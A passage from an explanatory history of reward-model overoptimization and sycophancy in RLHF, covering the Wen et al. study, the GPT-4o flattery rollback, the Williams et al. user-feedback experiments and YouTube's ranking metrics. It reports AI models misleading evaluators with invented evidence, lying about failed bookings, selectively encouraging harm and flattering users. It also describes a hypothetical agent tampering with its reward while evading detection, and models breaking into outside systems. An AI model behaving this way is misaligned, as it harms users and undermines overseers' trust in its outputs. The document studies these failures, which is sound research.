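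The gold scores in these later experiments all came from models or known answers, so the experiments don't show what happens when a policy becomes more persuasive to the people whose approval is supposed to measure quality.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version against a reward model built from human judgments of such arguments, and another against a general reward model built from users' preferences between chatbots. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs, and its reward depended on whether they passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

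The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. For each task, they sampled 250 questions and had evaluators judge the model's output from before and after RLHF, without telling them which version they were seeing. Evaluators had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more for correct judgments.

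RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their output more often. The last column below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
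| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They also more often expressed high confidence that a wrong output was right. The confidence figures are less reliable than the error rates, because the payment scheme was designed to discourage people from answering "50 percent".

After training, the question-answering models cherry-picked or invented evidence for wrong answers, much as the WebGPT researchers had feared. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests despite being partly wrong.

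The programming result is less surprising, since a reward based on two simple tests doesn't penalize most mistakes. The question-answering result is stronger evidence about RLHF because both reward models came from real human preferences, and the researchers had not tried to make the model deceptive. But the models were small by later standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The study also compared only the start and end of training, so it doesn't show whether accuracy peaked partway through.

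This training would have looked like a success if the evaluators' approval had been the gold reward, and probably also if the gold reward had come from a model trained to imitate the evaluators. Sycophancy in a released product poses the same difficulty, because users may approve of flattery that doesn't serve them.

### Which findings have recurred

The rise and fall has recurred with noisy labels, without a separate reward model and with written criteria, so it was not an artifact of the 2022 set-up. However, Coste et al., Wolf et al. and Khalaf et al. all used AlpacaFarm gold models and small Pythia policies, so the evidence is less varied than one would expect from the number of papers. Rafailov et al. and Yang et al. used different judges, so their results are more valuable as independent checks.

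The exact formulas have much weaker support. The DPO results fit two of them about equally well, and those from repeated retraining match the predicted gains only loosely. A developer can reasonably expect that hard optimization of a flawed proxy may eventually make the output worse, but can't assume that the location of the peak, or even the shape of the curve, will match someone else's experiment.

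## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, a fault users noticed

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. Over the weekend, users complained that it flattered them. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. These dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

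This discovery is the hardest in this history to credit to a laboratory. OpenAI had tested the update and released it anyway, and the public outcry came before any announcement of a fault.

### A toaster and a trolley

Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that users spent the weekend posting examples of ChatGPT's suddenly excitable personality. In the BBC report *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken describes a Reddit user who told ChatGPT about stopping their medication and received the reply "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". Another user claimed to have steered a trolley away from a toaster and into several animals, and posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT praised the decision.

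These are users' own reports. OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case but accepted the general complaint. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X, "It glazes too much" ("glazing" is slang for heavy flattery), according to Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI later said the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The toaster prompt was in effect an informal test for sycophancy, in which the user described a plainly bad decision and checked whether the chatbot would approve. Anyone could judge the result without knowing about reward models, whereas the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues had to find mistakes in arguments about a long passage.

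### Several changes at once

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behavior. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

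OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback, which can favor agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a model is equally likely to give an honest answer or a flattering one, and the primary signal scores the honest answer 1 point higher. Each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4 points. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy gives these results.

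| Changes adopted | Honest answer's lead in total reward | Probability of the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.005% |
| Any one | 0.6 | 0.2% |
| Any two | 0.2 | 12% |
| All three | −0.2 | 88% |

A team that tried each change separately would have seen almost no flattery.

OpenAI did not publish the real weights or say what happened when it removed one change at a time, so its explanation is plausible but hard to check. It also found that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research makes it more likely that memory contributed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) placed a user profile directly before a question and measured how often 14 models endorsed claims that they should have challenged. The profile raised that rate by about 7 percentage points.

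### What the tests showed

OpenAI also tested the combined model. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts rather than live users, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users received the new version. Users in the A/B tests preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four of the more than 40 current and former employees interviewed for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

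The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward signal because they counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the signal was based on. A model that has learned to earn approval should do well on them. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had warned against evaluating a model with the people who trained it, but OpenAI relied on its users' feedback for both training and evaluation.

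It is less clear why people who liked the model in testing, or others like them, would object to it within days. Compliments that are pleasant at first may become tiresome with repetition, and OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The people who complained online may also have been unrepresentative of users. OpenAI released no satisfaction figures for that weekend, so nobody outside the company can tell whether most users disliked the update.

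Experienced staff also talked to the model before launch, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". OpenAI said that some testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but that none of the hands-on testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, partly because some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, before the decision to launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

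Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal finding. If the employees are right, people inside OpenAI identified the fault before the public did, and the company released the model anyway. Even by OpenAI's account, its testers had noticed that something was wrong. The public then showed that the fault was serious enough to withdraw the update.

OpenAI did not test the update for sycophancy before deployment. Its published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, and it had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance, but these were not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI released the update because the metrics were good, despite a few testers' unfavorable impressions. It later called this "the wrong call", and promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests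 look good.

Some of the sycophancy evidently existed before the April update, so the changes in that update can't explain all of it, and the rollback removed only part of it. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included the late March one. During March, company leaders had also received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries treat these emails as an early warning, though the senders were delighted with ChatGPT.

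### Sycophancy in earlier experiments

Researchers had been studying sycophancy for years by then. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave a poem or an argument more positive feedback if the user claimed to have written it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 percent of questions when users challenged its answers.

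The researchers then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. The researchers used these comparisons to predict which answer the labeler had chosen:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ),

where φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is the weight of that feature. The formula predicted 71.3 percent of choices in pairs it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. The data rewarded truthfulness too.

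Sharma and colleagues also optimized answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2. Best-of-n sampling, with n up to 32, made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

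In another test, the reward model scored answers that corrected a user's misconception against answers that agreed with it persuasively. The researchers had selected each agreeable answer from 4,096 attempts, so these were unusually convincing. The reward model scored the agreeable answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

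Bhattacharjee and colleagues re-examined the preference data with a method that separates justified agreement from sycophancy. In each of three datasets, they measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where the user was right. These results weaken the claim that labelers generally reward flattery.

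One of their results, though, is especially relevant to ChatGPT because it comes from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the chatbot answer they prefer, which is closer to clicking a thumbs-up than paid labeling is. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference there was 23.4 points in favor of the more agreeable answer. In Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries, the difference was 2.3 points in favor of the less agreeable answer.

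Even a slight preference can have a large effect after optimization. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that light optimization changes the probability that a model agrees with a user's false belief by approximately

Cov(A, r) / β,

where A is 1 if an answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't, r is the reward, β is the KL penalty coefficient, and the covariance is over the initial policy's answers. If agreeing answers score higher on average, the model becomes more sycophantic.

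The effect grows exponentially under stronger optimization. Suppose the initial policy agrees with the user 10 percent of the time, and agreeing always adds 0.1 points to the reward of an otherwise identical answer, so that the agreeing answer has a predicted win rate of only 52.5 percent. With β at 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^5, or about 148, and agrees 94 percent of the time. Real answers differ in many other ways, and training may stop before it reaches the optimal policy. Shapira and colleagues also point out that earlier evidence for this amplification was mostly observational.

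### Simulated thumbs-up ratings

The experiment closest to the April update came out in November 2024. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They wrote 28 scenarios of four kinds: therapy-like conversations, requests to book tickets, requests for advice about risky actions, and political questions. From these they generated 128,000 opening prompts. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users and then trained on the conversations they rated especially high or low.

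The main chatbot, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, almost always behaved well at first. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users to take drugs if they wanted to and claiming that failed bookings had gone through. In the therapy scenarios, the researchers then let only 2 percent of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else.

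Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to stop this, even when it made up as much as 75 percent of the total. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenarios, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues chose scenarios in which they expected trouble, and no real people took part. They also trained on the ratings directly, without a separate reward model, so the experiment shows what can happen when approval is a poor guide to users' interests, not what can happen when a reward model misjudges approval.

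These studies make it hard to call the April update a public discovery of a new type of failure. Researchers had found that preference data could reward agreement, and that training on user ratings could produce harmful flattery, before OpenAI's users ran into either problem. The users detected an instance of a known type of failure in a particular product.

A test for sycophancy might have caught the fault in GPT-4o earlier. Anthropic had such an evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and Sharma and colleagues released theirs in 2023. Williams and colleagues found that the 2023 evaluation often failed to detect their most harmful chatbots, particularly when the chatbots targeted only a few users. But GPT-4o flattered people so widely that they noticed within a weekend, so even a fairly crude test would probably have detected some sycophancy.

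### How well the case fits overoptimization

Reinforcement learning trains a model on new answers that no user has rated, so OpenAI's thumbs-up signal presumably came from a learned reward model that predicted ratings. ChatGPT then scored higher on measures of approval, while OpenAI judged that its answers had gotten worse. This resembles overoptimization, but OpenAI published no curve of proxy reward against true reward.

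Comparing the old and new versions of GPT-4o can't show whether overoptimization made the answers more flattering, because the versions differed in more than the strength of optimization. The update may have pushed the model too far toward a reasonable target, or it may have given the model a worse target from the start. With a worse target, the answers could get steadily more flattering from the first step of training, without improving first.

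Whether the update was an improvement depends on the choice of gold reward. It seems to have raised thumbs-up ratings and return visits, but it failed to make ChatGPT what OpenAI wanted it to be, and many users disliked it once they had seen more of it. The main problem was therefore probably a mismatch between users' ratings and the designers' goals, as it had been with the copied summaries in 2019. It is unknown whether the reward signal also exaggerated how much users liked flattery.

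Meta published the kind of measurements OpenAI did not. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of Meta AI's answers users would mark with a heart, or Love reaction. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1 percent of messages. The researchers combined this reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, whose weights were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3, and trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They tested each version on users with at least a million prompts.

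| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Slightly lower | Lower |
| 0.3 | +28% | Lower still | About as low as at 0.1 |

Users did give these versions more hearts, so the reward model had correctly predicted that they would like them more. But the model's tone became bubblier, and heavy optimization could lead it to end conversations with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Over this range, the reward tracked user approval well but not overall quality, at least if the other two reward models are right. Han and colleagues varied the weight of one reward rather than the distance from the initial policy, so this isn't a standard overoptimization curve either. It does show that a company can measure the trade-off between approval and quality before a full release.

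### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI later traced another odd habit to a reward signal and published more of the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to check for those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch.

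The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4, when both users and employees noticed it. OpenAI found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select for the chatbot, produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which could explain some of this. To look for other causes, the researchers compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality favored outputs that mentioned the creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Some of the model's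 outputs had also gone into the data for later supervised training, which could spread the mentions further.

The goblin case is better evidence about a reward signal than anything OpenAI released on the GPT-4o update, because the researchers compared scores for the same tasks and tracked the habit during training. It is weaker evidence of reward-model overoptimization, because OpenAI did not say whether the Nerdy reward came from a model trained on human comparisons and reported no ratings that fell as the goblins became more frequent. The habit most resembles the stock phrases OpenAI acknowledged when it launched ChatGPT.

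Credit for the discovery is also divided between users, whose complaints about overfamiliarity prompted the first investigation, and an employee, who suggested looking for goblins. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, and employees who tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately.

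## Why laboratories found it before users did

When users complained about GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, researchers had been describing failures of learned rewards for almost eight years. The table compares the main cases. Its last column shows whether each fault probably came from a reward model that departed from the human judgments it was trained on, or from human judgments that departed from what the designers wanted.

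| Case | Who noticed first | What exposed it | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless rallies in Pong, 2017 | Researchers | The hidden game score | Reward model |
| Robot hand in front of the camera, 2017 | Researchers, it seems | Not reported | Human judgments |
| Frozen reward models in Atari, 2018 | Researchers | The hidden game score | Reward model |
| Robot "delusions", 2019 | Researchers | Watching the robot | Reward model |
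| Gibberish without a KL penalty, 2019 | Researchers | Reading samples | Classifier used as the reward |
| Copied summaries, 2019 | Researchers | Reading summaries and counting copied sentences | Human judgments |
| Reddit summaries at 250 nats, 2020 | Researchers | Labelers' ratings | Reward model |
| Therapy for every complaint, 2022 | Researchers | Replies during development | Mostly the labels |
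| ChatGPT's wordiness and stock phrases, 2022 | OpenAI, by launch day | Not reported | Both, according to OpenAI |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Staff, according to employees; otherwise users | Ordinary conversations | Mostly users' ratings |
| Goblins, 2025–2026 | Users and employees | Counting words | Unknown |

Researchers or developers noticed the failure first in every case before 2025, and possibly in GPT-4o's case too. Several plausible explanations account for different parts of this pattern.

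### Research came before the products

Users had little chance of finding overoptimization in a language model before January 2022, when OpenAI made InstructGPT the default in its API. The Atari, GPT-2 and Reddit papers were all public by then, so the timing is enough to explain why laboratories found the early cases first.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. Companies therefore had little reason to hurry the method into products. He says the 2020 summarization project polished the method until it seemed ready for production, and some of the team then began to apply it. The paper from that project also contained the curve of falling human ratings.

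The order of events does not explain what happened after 2022. By 2025, ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users and the research on sycophancy was public, yet OpenAI still released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

### Where the search takes place

Reward-model overoptimization develops during training, so if a product team with no interest in AI safety had invented RLHF, the team would probably still have found the problem before its customers did.

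In the invented example with three answers, the initial policy gives the strange answer once in a thousand outputs. A tester who reads 100 outputs has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. A training run of 2 million outputs, the number Ziegler and colleagues used, would produce it about 2,000 times even at that rate. Each time, the reward model gives it the highest score of the three, and training makes it more likely. If training reaches the optimum at β = 0.25, the strange answer makes up 85 percent of the output, and the developer's staff, who are the first to read samples, will see it after reading a few.

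Best-of-n sampling is a partial exception, because the system generates several answers to each new question and returns the one the reward model scores highest. In a released product built like WebGPT, a user could be the first person to read a bad answer chosen this way.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Recommender systems also optimize for signs of what people prefer, but much of the search happens in public.

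In *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), a post for video creators, YouTube admitted that it had designed its search results and suggestions to drive views, which rewarded videos that attracted clicks whether or not viewers kept watching. The post gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. Viewers were watching more than 4 billion hours a month, so the fault had appeared in a very large live product.

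*On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) dates the discovery to 2011 and illustrates it with a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on a video that appears from its title and thumbnail to show the match, but finds a person in a bedroom talking about it. The next two suggestions are also videos of fans talking, and each click counts as a success.

YouTube began using watch time to choose suggested videos in March 2012 and to rank search results that October. *YouTube search, now optimized for time watched*, published that October, reported that experiments had led to "less clicking, more watching". Views fell by 20 percent as soon as YouTube added watch time to its recommendations, while total viewing time rose. If both results came from the same change, the average view became more than 25 percent longer.

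Watch time was also a flawed measure. Some creators shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither would help, because it was optimizing for the length of the whole viewing session. It also cited the increase in viewing time as evidence that its recommendations had improved, even though the new system was built to increase viewing time. In 2021 it acknowledged that "not all watchtime is equal", since people sometimes regret staying up late watching random videos.

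YouTube then began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and trained a model to predict the ratings of people who didn't answer. It checked the predictions against survey answers it had held back. This is a good test of whether the model matches the people it learned from, but not of whether their satisfaction is the right target. A viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube doesn't want to recommend such videos, so it uses separate human judgments of quality to overrule the satisfaction signals.

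*Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary of a research paper on a later version of the system, quotes the paper's reason for all these substitutes: "we rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction". It also quotes the paper as saying that ranking by click-through rate often promotes deceptive videos.

The comparison supports the explanation based on where the search happens. In RLHF, the policy tries out millions of answers against the reward model in private. On YouTube, creators do much of this search by trying out thumbnails and titles against the live ranking and keeping what works. This is an adversarial effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, and it can't fully appear until the system is public. The developer also needs live viewers to learn what gets clicked and watched.

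The eBay translation project falls between the two because it used public feedback but trained offline. The researchers found the fault there, which suggests that where optimization happens matters more than where the feedback comes from. Developers get the first chance to see a failure that arises in training, but they can still miss it. OpenAI optimized GPT-4o in-house, and the model's flattery reached the public anyway.

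YouTube's case is also hard to classify as either laboratory or public discovery. By its own account, the company noticed the problem, but in a system already in use, and every viewer who abandoned a misleading video had noticed something wrong too. In its posts, YouTube doesn't say whether complaints or internal data prompted the change, or whether the ranking in 2011 used a learned prediction of clicks or a simpler count.

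### Optimization beyond any product's settings

Researchers produced some of the worst outputs only because they wanted to see them. No product team would have had a reason to train the policy that produced the Reddit template, or to generate 60,000 answers to a single question.

There is less direct evidence that product teams stop early, though human ratings in the WebGPT and InstructGPT projects helped show how much optimization was too much.

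Stopping optimization when human ratings peak protects users only from text that people dislike. If raters enjoy flattery, the policy with the best ratings may be especially flattering.

Several discoveries were accidents, including the robots' delusions, the therapy advice at Anthropic and, by the second-hand account, the wedding parties. Deliberate over-optimization therefore also doesn't explain who noticed the failure first. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers had frequently observed overoptimization but had not carefully measured it, because human labels were so expensive. Strong optimization made the measurements possible, but researchers made many of the observations without special effort.

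### Failures that anyone can see

Anyone can see, without a plot of gold reward, that "easily easily easily!" is a bad continuation of a story. Releasing a model that wrote this way would quickly embarrass a company, and its own staff would very probably notice the problem first. This is the best explanation for why the gibberish never reached the public.

The explanation applies only to extreme cases. Stiennon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that when a summarizer made up facts, its mistakes were fairly low-risk and easy to spot, but that more powerful systems would probably make subtler ones. Even mistakes in summaries may be harder to spot than they suggested. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 experiment in which people checked a model's summaries with no time limit and still missed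 more than half of the critical errors. The same kind of task can therefore produce both obvious failures and ones that careful readers miss.

Repetition, such as the wedding parties or ChatGPT's stock phrases, is also obvious only to someone who reads many outputs. A customer who asks one question a day may miss it, although customers can share examples with each other, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery.

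### What the researchers were looking for

Researchers had also known since 2016 that a learned reward might have loopholes. After the 2019 summarizer turned out to copy its source, Stiennon and colleagues checked whether their new models were merely optimizing for copying or length. Copying had not returned, but length differences accounted for about a third of the larger policy's lead over the supervised model. OpenAI therefore knew about the tendency toward longer outputs two years before it described ChatGPT as too wordy.

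But people could also find the failure without expecting it. Routine evaluation of the finished systems revealed it in Paulus and colleagues' summarizer and the eBay translation systems.

Expecting a failure doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch it. Ziegler and colleagues took precautions against exploitation of the reward model and still missed the copying while collecting labels. In 2023, Casper and colleagues warned that costs would push companies to take free feedback from the users of their products, and that this data could be biased. Within two years, OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training and launched the updated model without testing it for sycophancy.

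### Who can see the reward

People who use a chatbot never see the reward scores used to train it. Users could post screenshots of GPT-4o praising a bad decision, but only OpenAI could examine the reward signals behind that praise.

Outsiders who infer the cause from a model's behavior can easily get it wrong. In the replies to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one reader cited the essay *Mysteries of mode collapse* as evidence of what RLHF does to a model. Another pointed out that the essay was about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained by supervised learning without RLHF. Participants in the same thread also disagreed about why Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released in Bing in early 2023, repeated itself and behaved badly when users provoked it. Some blamed the lack of RLHF, and others blamed poor training data. They were partly guessing how Microsoft had trained it, and none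 of them could check.

This explains why developers usually make the diagnosis, but not why they notice the fault first, since viewers, customers and readers can all notice symptoms.

Developers also struggle to detect overoptimization during training without new labels for the kind of output the policy is currently producing, because the proxy reward rises whether or not the output is improving. Casper and colleagues point out that developers usually learn a reward model because they have no true reward to consult. They have to judge the reward model indirectly, by training a policy against it and asking people about the results. Human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so the two tend to fail together. Casper and colleagues suggest tracking the KL divergence, or the disagreement among several reward models, as a warning sign.

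Researchers who caught the failure could compare the reward with something else, such as a game score, fresh ratings or their own reading of the outputs. Researchers outside the companies that sell chatbots can now make this comparison too. Huang, Coste, Wolf and their colleagues all trained public models and could inspect both the reward and what they compared it with.

### What reached users

Laboratories found almost all of these failures first. Labelers reject gibberish and the Reddit template as soon as they compare the new model with the old one. The exceptions, such as longer answers and compliments, may pass that comparison because people often prefer them.

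Researchers caught two faults that evaluators had approved of, the robot hand and the copied summaries, but they had a clear idea of both tasks. The hand either held the object or it didn't, and a summary was supposed to be more than three sentences copied from the article. It is harder to say how long a chatbot's answer should be, or how much encouragement a nervous user should get. Reasonable people disagree about both, so a researcher can't settle either question for everyone by reading thirty replies.

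A company may also release a product despite recognizing a fault in it. OpenAI acknowledged ChatGPT's wordiness on launch day, so users who complained about it weren't reporting anything new. With GPT-4o's flattery, users were the first to persuade the company to act. OpenAI's account is that they were also the first to identify the problem, but by the employees' account, others had identified it earlier.

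### Failures that nobody published

The table lists only cases that people chose to report, and the wedding parties are known only because someone retold the story. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that research and product teams knew about many of RLHF's shortcomings, but that there had been little public work to organize them. Gao and colleagues' remark that researchers had "frequently observed" overoptimization also suggests that there were many more sightings than papers.

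This bias can make the laboratories' lead look smaller or larger than it is. If developers catch many failures and publish few, the lead is larger than it looks. Public failures such as GPT-4o's are hard to hide, so they may be overrepresented. On the other hand, a user's complaint enters this history only if someone connects it to a reward signal, and usually only the developer can do that. Users may have found many failures that are recorded only as support-forum complaints about a chatbot that has become annoying.

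The number of known cases depends heavily on how many are published or traced to their cause. Suppose, for illustration, that there are eight published laboratory cases and one public one. If laboratories publish a fifth of what they find and every public case becomes known, the real totals are 40 laboratory cases and 1 public case. If laboratories publish everything but only one public case in 20 is ever traced to its cause, the totals are 8 and 20. Nobody knows the true rates, so the counts are weak evidence, and the dates and circumstances of individual cases are more informative.

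A researcher can publish a strange result from a deliberately over-optimized summarizer without embarrassing anyone, but a company is more reluctant to approve a report that its current product has learned to please customers at their expense. The published record is therefore probably most complete for obvious, harmless failures, which are also the ones laboratories are best at finding.

Casper and colleagues proposed that companies using RLHF in important applications disclose more to the public or to auditors. The disclosures would include how the company chose and trained its evaluators, how it tested the reward model, what failures it expected, and how it would monitor the system after release. They noted that the US Federal Trade Commission asked OpenAI similar questions in 2023, but in response to problems ChatGPT had already had.

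### A cheap lesson or an easy one

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended the early work by arguing that it is hard to make progress on harder alignment problems before implementing basic solutions. People can argue for years about how a method will fail, he wrote, but they learn more by building it. His argument was more general, but the history of overoptimization fits it well. In 2016, overoptimization was a prediction about a fictional cleaning robot. By the end of 2020, OpenAI had measured it with human ratings, and it had affected only some Atari agents and a few thousand summaries. By the time ChatGPT came out, researchers already knew about fresh labels, KL penalties and early stopping as ways to limit it.

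Christiano also considered the objection that RLHF hides problems, because it removes behavior that looks bad and leaves behavior that looks fine but isn't. He answered that researchers can deliberately train a model under weak supervision and have stronger supervisors check the results. Wen and colleagues later ran an experiment much like this.

The 2020 curve probably took a few hundred hours of labeling at most, but a full accounting might also include RLHF's effect on the AI industry. One reader argued that RLHF was largely responsible for ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano thought RLHF mattered much less to the business, and another claim in the discussion was that supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. By the end of the exchange, estimates of how far ChatGPT's release had brought advanced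 AI forward included one to four weeks and 8 to 16 weeks. These estimates are guesses, and they concern the product more than the experiments.

Another commenter questioned the benefit, arguing that researchers could have waited because most research meant to build on RLHF had not worked well with GPT-3 and started working only with later models. Christiano himself expected most useful safety work to happen once systems were much closer to being dangerous, partly because they would not show the more interesting forms of reward hacking until then.

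Casper and colleagues argue that because RLHF optimizes for human approval, many of its failures will tend to be "ones that humans struggle to notice". Evaluators mark down the faults they notice, and training tends to remove them, while faults that evaluators overlook or enjoy survive. A long record of noticed failures therefore doesn't show how many others went unnoticed.

They give an example of a failure that would be very hard to spot. Suppose one kind of output is always worth 1 to an evaluator. Another kind is worth 10 when the evaluator recognizes its value, which happens 40 percent of the time, and 0 otherwise. In direct comparisons, the evaluator prefers the first kind 60 percent of the time, so a reward model trained on those comparisons will rank it higher. Yet the second kind averages 4 by the evaluator's own scores. A heavily optimized policy would produce the first kind every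 time, and its outputs would all look acceptable.

Good evidence supports the optimistic reading for errors that make labelers dislike the output. Researchers found these errors early, measured them and developed partial remedies. For errors that labelers approve of, the experiment by Wen and colleagues and the GPT-4o update both support the view of Casper and colleagues.

People replying to Christiano also disagreed about whether repairs to weak systems will work on strong ones. One participant expected a weak system that overpowers weak supervisors to resemble a strong system that overpowers strong ones in many ways, so that people could learn from several early cases. Another objected with a thought experiment in which an agent learns to tamper with the source of its reward, and its designers add a simple search that punishes it whenever tampering would be easy. The tampering stops, but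 a more capable agent might collect harmless-looking knowledge about its surroundings until it could assemble a plan the search would never detect.

The harms discussed in that thread go well beyond overoptimization, and so does a more recent episode. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that broke into outside systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* discusses reward hacking among its lessons, but the incident was a different failure from over-optimizing a reward model.

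Attempts to fix small systems have had mixed results. New labels closed the loopholes in Atari, but the filter that Williams and colleagues tried on their booking chatbot only shifted the problem elsewhere.
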